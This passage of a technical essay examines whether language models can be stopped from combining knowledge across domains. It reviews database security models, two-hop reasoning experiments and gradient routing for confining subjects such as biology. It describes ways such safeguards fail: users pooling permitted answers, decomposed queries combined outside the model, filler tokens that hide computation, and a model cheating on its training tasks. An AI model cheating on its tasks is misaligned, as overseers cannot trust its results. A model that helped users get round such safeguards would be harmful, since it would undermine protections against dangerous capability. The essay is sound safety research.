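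Even with averaging, the protection lasts only one token, because the modules can still pass facts to each other through the text they write. A working composition block would therefore have to track which domains had contributed to the text and switch off the bookings module whenever the text contained something from the calendars.

### The aggregation problem

Designers of secure databases have faced this difficulty since at least the 1980s. *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (Denning, Akl and colleagues, 1987) discusses it among the problems of databases that hold information at several levels of secrecy. A later survey for the US National Computer Security Center (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, *NCSC Technical Report*) defines the *aggregation problem* as the case where a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it.

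Sometimes the sensitive part is the link between two kinds of data. A company may let its staff see a list of employees and a list of salaries, but not who earns what. It can simply put the links in a separate table and restrict access to that table. A language model could likewise keep such links in a separate module with restricted access.

The solution works because somebody has recorded the links. But we can work out Ana's party from the calendar and the booking even if no document mentions it. Ashby and colleagues call this *inference*, and point out that all the data it uses can be at the lower level of secrecy. No information then needs to flow from the secret data, and the result is the same even if the secret was never in the database. Non-interference keeps a secret domain from influencing an answer, so it doesn't prevent inference when the permitted domains are enough to work out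 the secret.

In other cases, information is dangerous only in quantity. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is harmless but the whole book is classified. Suppose the book has 1,000 entries and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The agency could divide the book into ten blocks of 100 and let each employee see three of them, but then an employee who needs a number from a fourth block can't get it. If the agency instead limits how many entries each query can return, a patient employee can collect the whole book a few entries at a time. Some researchers consider policies of this kind fundamentally unsound.

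The problem has returned with AI agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls it "genuinely unsolved in the general case", partly because an agent may discover new sources as it works, so nobody can list the combinations of sources beforehand. The paper identifies partial measures, such as recording which sources a result depends on and restricting the combinations that a policy permits. It cites one monitor that tracks these dependencies and raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

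A policy can permit either of two items but not both. *Lattices for Security Policies* (Foley, 1990) gives the example of an operator who may learn an object's latitude or its longitude, but not its full position. Foley's model assigns latitude and longitude to separate classes and the pair to a higher class called "coordinate". A flow from either file to the operator passes the check, but a combined flow from both fails because it belongs to the coordinate class.

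This is a composition block in formal terms. Each flow is acceptable by itself, so to enforce the block, the system has to check the combination of everything that reaches the operator. Foley (1992) later gave policies with such exceptions a precise meaning based on non-interference. The logic of a composition block is therefore reasonably well understood, but it is harder to get a neural network to keep its sources separate enough to apply the check.

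### The Chinese wall

Financial firms have long had a rule that an analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans may not advise its competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash turned this rule into a mathematical model in which a person's access depends on what that person has already seen.

They group each company's files into a dataset, and group the datasets of competing companies into a *conflict of interest class*. A user may open a file if, for every file that the user has opened before,

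the two files belong to different conflict classes, or they belong to the same company

A new analyst can open any company's files. If she first reads about Oil Company A, she may still read about Bank A, but the system will block her from reading about Oil Company B. Had she started with Oil Company B, it would block Oil Company A instead. Brewer and Nash prove that nobody can read about more than one company in each class of competitors, so a firm with files on five competing car makers needs at least five analysts to cover them all.

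For the office assistant, we could put calendars and bookings in one conflict class. Ana could use either one first, and would then lose access to the other. Nobody has to decide in advance who gets which domain, and the restriction also covers facts she learns in separate conversations.

Brewer and Nash also forbid a user from writing to one company's files while able to read another's confidential data. Suppose one analyst may read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another may read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, the second will have information on both oil companies. The text a language model writes raises the same problem.

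Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, pointed out that under this writing rule, an analyst who has read about two companies can no longer write anything. Sandhu's remedy is to distinguish people from the programs that run on their behalf. Ana could work for both a bank and an oil company, but each program she runs would handle the files of only one. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), which checked the model by computer, had to tighten several of the original definitions before it could prove the theorems.

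Conflict classes also fit scientific subjects less well than they fit companies. Each dataset belongs to exactly one class, and everything in a class conflicts with everything else in it. Suppose the bookings reveal the party when combined with either the calendars or a list of gifts, but the calendars and the gift list reveal nothing together. Putting all three in one class would needlessly stop Ana from using her calendar with the gift list.

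### Separate sessions and outside combination

Brewer and Nash insist that their rule must apply to a person across all the programs they use. If it applied to each program separately, a user could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. Similarly, a composition block that resets every session can't stop Ana from asking about her calendar in one session and the restaurant in another.

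To prevent this, the provider would have to record which domains contributed to each answer a person received, and be sure that nobody had two accounts. The record would still miss anything learned elsewhere. Brewer and Nash consider only what a user has already read on the computer. That is reasonable for confidential company plans, which an analyst is unlikely to find in a library, but in a dual-use science, half of a harmful combination may well be in a textbook.

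Users with different permissions can also pool the answers they get. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) studies a single model with a different set of restrictions for each user. It treats two users who share answers as holding the *join* of their permissions, which is the higher of their two access levels at each control point in the network. The paper derives restrictions for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Three of the joins were identical to the unrestricted model, because the restrictions acted on different parts of the network and each user had access to what the other lacked. The join is only a proxy for what two people could do, since they exchange answers and not parameters, but it shows that separate restrictions may do little to limit users who cooperate.

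Sandhu regarded this kind of sharing as beyond the reach of computer security, since a consultant who wants to pass on a secret can always do so by telephone. The recipient no longer has to be human. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that a model's separate answers, each of them permitted, can be combined outside the model to help with a task it would refuse. A provider's record of what each user has seen can't cover a combination made on someone else's computer, especially if some of the answers came from another company's model.

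## Experiments on whether models join facts learned separately

If models never joined facts they had learned from separate documents, a developer could train a model on two domains and prevent it from combining them just by keeping them in different documents. Several research groups have tested whether models join such facts by default. Small models often don't when they have to answer immediately, but the largest models increasingly do.

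The usual test is a *two-step question*, such as "Who has booked the big table on the day when Ana is free?" The answer depends on two facts, which day Ana is free (Friday) and who has booked the table that day. Friday is the middle item that connects them, and the question doesn't mention it. To answer immediately, a model has to find the middle item inside the network and then use it to look up the second fact. A model that writes a chain of thought can write down "Friday" first.

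### Invented couples

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used invented facts so that no model could have read the answers before. The facts described 693 trios, each with a person, their spouse, and the spouse's city of birth. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts. The two facts of a trio always appeared in separate documents, and each question and answer came in 30 wordings. To give the models a chance to learn to combine facts, the training data also included the two-step question for 450 of the trios (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without the intermediate step. The other 243 trios appeared only as single facts, and the team saved their two-step questions for the test.

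The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they scored no better than chance. On the two open models, where the team could measure loss, the loss on the correct city was about the same as on a city taken from another question, so the models weren't narrowly missing the answer.

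One possible cause is the order in which a network stores its facts. If the layers that recall Russ's spouse come after the ones that recall Hay's birthplace, the network retrieves the name "Hay" too late to look up the birthplace. The team tried to fix the order by training Llama on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-step questions using every layer. This didn't help. The order could not have been the whole explanation, because facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, which should have produced an accuracy of around 50%.

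They also tried rewarding the network for representing the middle person at a chosen point in its tenth layer. The network learned to do this for the trios it trained on, but not for new ones.

The models' inability to join separately learned facts persisted through several deliberate attempts to train it away, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop models from combining knowledge. But the inability depended heavily on the experimental set-up.

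### One natural fact is enough

When the team put both facts of a trio in the same training document, Llama answered some of the two-step questions without writing anything first. This may not be composition, though, because a document that mentions Russ and later Showing can teach the model to associate the two directly rather than through Hay.

Llama also had some success without fine-tuning when its prompt listed the facts about the relevant trio along with facts about ten other trios. The model didn't have to recall anything from its parameters, because it could use attention to find both facts in the prompt.

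The most important exception involved facts from pre-training. The team created 17 small datasets, each linking about 20 invented people to real things. One gave each person a favourite programming language. Llama could already name the creators of many of these languages, so the team could ask who created a particular person's favourite. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-step questions immediately.

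If Llama had joined every pair of facts it knew, it would have scored about 64%, so it made the connection perhaps a third of the time. That is far from reliable, but Llama can't have used a shortcut, because no earlier text could have linked an invented person to the creator of a real language. It had to combine a fact from fine-tuning with one from pre-training.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why one natural fact makes such a difference. They suspect the failures occur because a network represents "Hay" in one form when it has to produce the name as an answer and in another when it has to look up something about Hay. Training on single facts never requires the network to convert the first form into the second. Writing the name down does this automatically, because the model then reads it back as an ordinary token.

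### A hundred thousand invented people

Fine-tuning might store facts in an unusual way, so Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026). They invented 100,000 people and gave each one six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into two groups, always putting each person in the same group as their friend and enemy.

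The team trained the models on biographies of two groups of people. For the first group only, they added extra text, most of which combined facts about different people, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the first group, and tested them with questions about the remaining quarter and the second group. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine kinds of extra text.

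| Extra text about the first group | First group, single facts | First group, two steps | Second group, single facts | Second group, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts, written as triplets | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Combined facts that name the friend or enemy | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Combined facts that leave out the name | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds of combined facts, as sentences and triplets | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

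Text that skipped the intermediate step raised accuracy from almost zero to 54%, perhaps because the questions skip it too. Text that spelled out the step did not help by itself, but using both kinds together raised accuracy to 76%.

None of this helped with the second group. Forgetting can't explain the failure, since the model in the last row still got 82% of the single facts about these people right. Larger models did no better, although the largest had only 774 million parameters. A Llama-style model showed the same pattern.

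The 76% may overstate how often the model joined separate facts. The combined text covered everyone in the first group, including the people in the test, so the model may have been trained on some of the answers. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations tied to particular people instead of a general method for combining facts. If so, it should struggle with longer chains, and its accuracy on three-step questions was about 1% even in the first group.

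### Why the second fact is harder

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small eight-layer transformer. They taught it a set of artificial facts but left some of them out of every two-step training example, then tested it on chains containing the omitted facts. The model could learn to handle chains whose first fact had never appeared in a two-step example, but it always failed when the second fact had never appeared in one.

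The proposed explanation is that the upper layers never learn to look up the second fact. When a question concerns only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the item that links the two facts, which leaves the second lookup to the upper layers.

The team tested this by using a linear formula to predict the network's final state from its state after layer 5. The formula was almost perfect for single facts, so the upper layers were doing very little. It was less accurate for two-step questions, where the upper layers did more.

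This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues had no success when they moved the second facts to higher layers. Those layers learned to look up Hay's birthplace when "Hay" was in the question, but they may not have learned to do so when the lower layers supplied the name in a different form.

If this account is right, changes to the network or its training should remove the failure. Zhang and colleagues built a *looped transformer*, which runs information through the same layers more than once. The layers that find the middle item can then find the second fact on the next pass. The model succeeded on every kind of two-step question in their test, including those whose facts it had never seen combined.

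Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got a similar result without changing the network. They presented each fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position the second fact occupies in a two-step question. Accuracy on facts that had never been part of a combination rose from near zero to perfect. The method required two-step examples about other facts, and it worked only if those other facts also appeared with the placeholder.

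Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see people in combined text before it can answer two-step questions about them. Venuto and Venuto's placeholder experiment shows that this isn't always true. But their experiment used an artificial world with only 200 entities, where every fact had the same simple form, and they don't expect their exact format to carry over to natural language.

Another reason for caution about these repairs is that the usual experiments train a network only on the answers to questions, while language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, using a family of looped models they designed, called Baton, which pass the middle item to the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input token. When they trained only on answers, two of the three versions correctly answered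 almost every question whose middle item had never appeared in a two-step example. When they trained on every token, accuracy rose and then fell as the model lost its ability to join the two facts, although it still recalled both.

### Questions about the real world

Experiments with invented facts don't show whether models can join facts they learned in ordinary pre-training. Tests with real facts are more realistic, but they make it hard to tell whether a model has joined two facts or just remembered the answer. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer "the United States" because her name often appears near that country's name in its training data.

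Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude such cases. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped any question whose starting name appeared in the same document as its answer. They also dropped questions that a model could answer with the name removed. They then tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. Scores were about three times as high on average on a similar set without these precautions.

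On questions where GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 7.6% correctly without written reasoning and 92.8% with it. It got almost no questions right without written reasoning but wrong with it.

Without written steps, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly when the middle item was a country, but only 5.7% when it was a year. About 96% of the questions used a year, so the low overall score mostly reflects how badly models handled years. With a different mix of questions, the same model could have appeared very good at latent composition.

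Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better with countries because facts about countries more often appear together or in combination in training data. That would fit the effect of exposure in Karmim and colleagues' experiment. If they are right, removing documents that contain both the starting name and the answer doesn't remove all of a model's training in linking facts of that kind.

For one model, OLMo 7B, the team had the complete training data in the order used in training. They found 110 cases where OLMo had learned both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. In 13 of these, it joined the facts at some stage of training, although the starting name and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. In 12 of the 13, it had learned the individual facts before joining them. Ordinary pre-training can therefore produce latent composition from separate texts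 even in a fairly small model, but here it did so only occasionally.

### Larger models

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the joining step by itself. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three more people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group. Since all the information is in the prompt, the model doesn't need to recall anything from training.

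Even this was too hard for nearly all the models in the study, which had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on one to two trillion tokens. They could repeat a birth year stated directly in the prompt at least 99% of the time. On the two-step version, most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The best, transformers with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

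These models were only pre-trained, so their results may understate what a finished model of the same size can do. But the result suggests that even the simplest latent joining appears late in training. Small experiments can't rule it out in larger models.

Models can join facts they learned separately. By the start of 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could correctly answer 60% of two-step questions about real facts, and 34% of three-step questions, without written reasoning. A typical question asked who won a certain Nobel Prize in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of some element. Few documents would connect those facts, and always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%. The much older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions.

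Users can't fully turn off Gemini's reasoning, so there is a small chance that hidden steps inflated its scores. Part of the score also came from *filler tokens*, which are extra tokens with no useful content. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%. The numbers give the network more positions at which to compute, but someone who inspected the text for intermediate steps would find none.

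Progress has been somewhat uneven. On the same questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. At that time, every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done better, often joining four or five facts immediately on a small set of new questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol joined about two or three. Some observers think Astra's improvement comes partly from looping, which would fit the results in small models, but nobody has isolated looping's effect.

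A broader measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. The UK AI Security Institute estimates 30 minutes, based only on mathematics. Before Astra, the same forecasters had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

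Many of those tasks supply their information in the prompt or test skills other than recall, so the time horizon doesn't directly measure whether a model can join facts from separate domains. Still, Astra improved clearly on tasks that require several steps in sequence, including chains of lookups, and the small transformers failed at this kind of task.

### Can separate documents block composition?

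If a model has trouble joining facts that it never saw together, a developer might try to create a composition block by deleting every training document that connects two domains. The model would still learn each domain from the remaining documents, and the developer would not have to change the network.

There is some support for the idea that dangerous capabilities can be contained by stopping models from combining knowledge. This is most likely to work when the facts are rarely linked, the model is small, and it has to answer immediately. Under these conditions, Balesni and colleagues found that models still failed to join facts after hundreds of examples of doing so correctly. Karmim and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning models on two-step questions did not improve their answers about people outside the exposed group.

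But real domains differ from the invented worlds in these experiments. An invented person appears in a handful of sentences, while a scientific term appears in thousands, many of which connect it to other things. Neighbouring sciences may also share much of their vocabulary. As middle items, these shared terms could work more like countries than like years, in which case a model might join facts through them quite easily. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove ordinary textbooks as well as the few documents that state a harmful connection.

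The approach also fails once the model can write out intermediate steps. Letting GPT-4o write down the middle item raised its score from 7.6% to 92.8%, with no new knowledge or training. The model had trouble joining the facts, not recalling them, so separating the documents did not prevent it from answering in writing. A provider could forbid a model to write intermediate steps, but this would make it worse at many ordinary tasks, and a user could get around the rule by asking for the two facts separately.

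Putting one of the facts in the prompt has a similar effect, because it removes one of the two lookups that the network otherwise has to do in sequence. If the user mentions that Ana is free only on Friday, the middle item is already in the text, and the model has to recall only the booking. If the user mentions the booking instead, the model has to recall when Ana is free and match that day to the text. Balesni and colleagues tested prompts containing both facts, not just one. Many AI agents work with search results and documents in their prompts, so one of the facts would often be there without any effort by the user.

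Even for immediate answers, this kind of block would be fragile because it depends on features of training unrelated to safety. In the small experiments, adding either a placeholder token or a second pass through the same layers removed the failure. Developers have good commercial reasons to improve reasoning, and a change made for that purpose could remove the block unintentionally. These experiments separated facts only in the training text, so they did not test the more deliberate approach of confining each domain to its own parameters.

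## Training experiments that confine a subject to chosen parameters

A network can store two subjects in the same parameters even when they appear in separate documents. *Gradient routing* alters the training rule so that documents on a chosen subject change only the parameters reserved for it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. It trains the reserved parameters together with the rest of the network, usually from the start, whereas Tiwari and colleagues had trained each module alone on top of a frozen model.

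### One masked update

A developer first labels some of the training documents as belonging to the subject and chooses the parameters that will form its module. The remaining parameters are the core. When the network reads a labelled document, every parameter helps to predict the next token, as usual. The difference comes afterwards, when the training program multiplies each gradient by a number called a mask:

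new value = old value − (step size × mask × gradient)

For a labelled document, the mask is 1 in the module and 0 in the core, so training updates only the module. For any other document, the mask is 1 everywhere. When training ends, the developer ablates the module, which removes whatever the network stored only there.

Suppose the office assistant has two parameters, r in the core and f in the module. Its score for "the table for twelve is on Friday" is r + f, and the correct score is 1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient for each parameter is (r + f) − 1. We start with r = 0.2 and f = 0, so both gradients are −0.8. The step size is 0.5.

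| | r | f | Score | Score after ablating f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| After an ordinary update | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| After a masked update | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training spreads the fact over both parameters, so ablating f removes only part of it. After the masked update, ablating f returns the score to its starting value.

Suppose the next document mentions the same booking but is unlabelled. The score is already 0.6, so the gradient is −0.4 and r rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If f had been switched off while the network read this document, the gradient would have been −0.8 and r would have risen to 0.6. The module halves what the core learns from the unlabelled document because it already supplies part of the prediction.

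This is a simple form of *absorption*, the tendency of unlabelled documents to train the module that already specializes in their subject. Cloud and colleagues proposed it to explain why routing a few examples seemed to confine a much wider range of knowledge. Training on labelled documents builds useful features in the module. Those features also help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the core to learn from. If absorption works well, a developer doesn't have to find every document on a subject, as they would with data filtering.

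### California, trees and viruses

The first evidence came from a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", the team let the gradient reach only one of the numbers that make up the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the output token most closely tied to that number was "California", followed by words such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the team had not restricted the gradient for those words.

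Adding a fixed amount to this one number made the model write about California, though not always sensibly. In one sample, it wrote, "The California wine industry is the third largest industry in Florida." The separation was also imperfect, since the 300 closest tokens included "villain" and "timeout".

The team then tried to remove a subject from a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a tree, a forest or a woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 units to the MLP in each of the first five layers, routed the tree stories to those units, and deleted the units after training. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

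With only some of the tree stories labelled, the method removed more of the model's ability on tree stories than filtering out the labelled ones did. It also did better than a design with two separate experts, one for labelled tree stories and one for everything else. In that design, ablating the tree expert made the model better at tree stories unless the labels were complete. The other expert had learned from the unlabelled tree stories, and the tree expert could not absorb any of that learning because it was switched off when the model trained on them.

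But routing also made the model worse at stories without trees, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed. Given a prompt about a big oak tree, the routed model wrote broken sentences such as "So one day it got a yummy." A model that had never seen the tree stories wrote fluently about an oak called Bob who goes to the store to buy thread. Neither model could write sensibly about trees, but the routed one had also lost some of its grammar. A high loss on tree stories doesn't reveal this additional damage.

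The largest early test tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers. Ablating these units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the model needed repair before anyone could tell what knowledge it had lost.

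The team therefore retrained the model briefly on ordinary text and then on two virology papers. The loss on ordinary text fell to within 0.03 of its original level, while the loss on virology stayed 0.18 above. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation only reduced that gap to 0.17, so the model hadn't just become worse at those tokens. The retraining used about 4,000 passages of ordinary text but only two virology papers, repeated many times, though, and a wider selection of papers might have closed more of the gap.

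### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a better version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In every layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP's units (out of 2,048 or 4,096 in their main experiments) for the forget set. These reserved parts form the module. The training program treats each document according to its label.

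| Document | While the network predicts | While the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | Everything is active | Only the module changes |
| Labelled as something else | The module is off | Only the core changes |
| Unlabelled | Everything is active | Everything changes |

The middle row trains the core to work without the module, so ablating the module later does less damage. The last row makes absorption possible but gives up strict non-interference. Because the module is active while the core learns from unlabelled text, the forget set can still influence the core indirectly, by changing how much error the core has to correct.

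Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to activations, the outputs that units pass on, whereas the new method masks the parameters themselves. The reason is how an MLP learns. One set of weights computes the activations of its units, and a second set turns those activations into the output added to the residual stream. Gradients travel backwards from the output to the second set, then through the units to the first set and on to earlier layers.

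A mask on the units stops the gradient between the two sets of weights. A forget document therefore doesn't update the first set, but it still updates the second, which the gradient reaches before the mask, so some of the subject leaks into the core. The mask also blocks part of the gradient that earlier layers need, including any module parameters there, so even the permitted learning is somewhat distorted.

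Selective gradient masking instead computes the whole gradient normally, then sets the core's entries to zero. Both sets of core weights stay unchanged, and the module receives the correct gradient. This made a large difference on the Wikipedia task described below, where the activation method ended with about the same losses as a model with biology filtered out that had completed only 20% of its training.

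### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

Shilov and colleagues first tested their method by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could leave some of the Spanish unlabelled and see how much the model learned from it.

When filtering missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the model's loss on Spanish fell quickly. With selective gradient masking, it fell much more slowly. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the ablated model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, at about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. If the labels are perfect, masking has no such advantage to offset its weaker English, so filtering is the better choice.

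To express how much Spanish got into the core, the team defined *leakage*:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Filtering always has 100% leakage, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses.

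The team trained models of four sizes, from 8 to 64 million parameters, and leakage fell as the models grew. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. If the trend continued, the method would be more reliable in the large models that people worry about most, but those models have far more than 64 million parameters.

The true leakage figures may be somewhat higher than those reported. Ablation can leave a model giving Spanish words absurdly low probabilities, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. The team corrected for this elsewhere by adjusting the overall probability of each token before measuring the loss, but did not do so when measuring leakage.

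Spanish and English also differ in most of their vocabulary, which should make them easier to separate than two sciences.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels were naturally incomplete, because articles about other subjects also contain plenty of biology.

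Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computing an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A 99% penalty on biology means an ordinary model would need 1% as much computing.

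| Compute penalty | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% to 6% |

The filters made training on general knowledge more efficient because the computing saved on biology went to other subjects. Selective gradient masking made it about 6% less efficient (5% by another of the paper's calculations). That seems a modest loss for removing a subject, although filtering would avoid it.

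With selective gradient masking, the model learned less biology than under either filter, but kept much of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed. This is consistent with absorption, in which the biology in a medical article goes mostly to the module and the rest to the core. The penalty on related sciences was still substantial, at 38% compared with 7% for the weak filter. Repeating the experiment with military history gave a similar pattern.

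The team also fine-tuned the models on biology until each regained the original model's loss on that subject. This took only 13 million biology tokens for a model treated with representation misdirection (RMU), an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the text it is meant to forget. The ablated model needed 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 85 million for the weakly filtered one. The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, so restoring the subject to the ablated model took about two-thirds of that amount.

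Part of this resistance might have come from the model being worse in general. To check, the team repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about as good as the ablated model's. The ablated model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of its biology knowledge had apparently survived in an easily recoverable form. Even so, it resisted recovery much better than models that had undergone unlearning.

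Loss is an indirect measure of what a model can do. The team showed that the increase was spread widely across the biology text, rather than coming from a few words the model found almost impossible to predict. But models this small score too poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge for those tests to show whether the ablated model had lost the ability to answer biology questions. A modest change in average loss could hide that the model still knows a useful fact, or exaggerate the importance of a fact it lost.

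With the settings that gave the best removal, the model was poor at biology even before ablation, with its module switched on, and had a penalty of 85%. The module was too small to store much biology, and biology articles could not improve the core. When the team enlarged the module and let biology articles change some shared parameters, the penalty before ablation fell to 30%, while the penalty after ablation fell from 99% to 88%. A provider who wants to offer biology to some users would have to accept that some biology knowledge remains after ablation in order to have a module that is useful when switched on. Roland and colleagues later put several switchable modules in one model.

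### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

The results so far show that something limits what the core learns from unlabelled text. This could happen in at least two ways. The module could make the error smaller, so that both parameters change less, as in the example with r and f. It could also take a larger share of the remaining change, because its features are already relevant to the subject.

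Shilov and colleagues looked for unequal shares by measuring the size of the gradient in each part of the network relative to the size of that part's parameters. They ran the bilingual model on new stories in both languages without masks. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the module than in the core, and English stories produced larger ones in the core. The module also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

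The core was less selective, as its gradients from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. If gradient size alone mattered, the core should have learned more from unlabelled Spanish than the leakage figures suggest. Shilov and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the direction of the gradients also matters, since two changes of the same size can have very different effects.

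More recent evidence is weaker. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used gradient routing to confine a model's cheating on its training tasks to one module of new parameters. In small exploratory experiments, gradient sizes did not clearly separate this module from the other new parameters. The setting was very different from the bilingual model's, because they added all of these parameters to a finished model and routed a type of behaviour, not a subject. Still, the result means the pattern in the bilingual model may not be general.

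The same work includes the largest gradient routing experiments so far, on models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning (training by reward) and 32 billion in fine-tuning. The experiments are some evidence that the method works beyond tiny networks. They don't show that a developer could confine biology while pre-training a model of that size, because these models had already learned their subjects through ordinary training.

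It is fairly well established that routing limits the effect of missed labels in small models. Why it does so is less certain, which matters because a developer would be relying on absorption for the documents that nobody had found.

### Two confined subjects in one model

Ablation removes one ingredient of a combination, such as the booking for Ana's party. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could restore it in the prompt, as with filtering.

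A composition block has to stop the model from combining two modules' knowledge while both modules are on. Gradient routing doesn't do this, because it only controls which parameters learn from a document. The calendar and bookings modules still add to the same residual stream, so the core can combine their facts.

Training may even make this easier. When the model trains on a booking, the gradient reaches the bookings module through the later layers of the core, so the module learns to encode its knowledge in a form that those layers can turn into the right words. If the calendar module does the same, the core receives both facts in usable forms.

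Absorption also requires the modules to be active together. Knowledge would be easier to keep apart in separate experts that never run at the same time, but in the experiment with tree stories, such experts failed as soon as some labels were missing. A developer can't easily get both the robustness of gradient routing and the isolation of separate experts in one design.

None of this proves that a model would combine knowledge from two confined subjects. Small models often fail to combine facts from separate documents even when they can store the facts anywhere in their parameters, and confinement might make that failure more common. Someone could test this by training two modules, asking questions that need one fact from each, and comparing the answers with those of an ordinary model that knows the individual facts equally well. Neither Cloud and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues ran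 such a test; they measured how well a model predicted one subject at a time.

Gradient routing might be a more direct way to create a composition block. A developer could label the documents that connect two subjects, route them to a third module, and ablate only that module. If this worked, absorption would also route unlabelled connecting documents there, and the model would keep its knowledge of both subjects. This would resemble the database designer's separate table of sensitive links and have the same weakness when no document records the link.

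### When abilities can be separated

"Gradient Routing" had already shown how closely two abilities can be tied together in a much simpler network, which compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. When the network was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, without any special measures, a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 just as accurately from the compressed form. Strokes and loops are useful for every digit, so leaving out 0 to 4 did not stop the network from learning to encode them.

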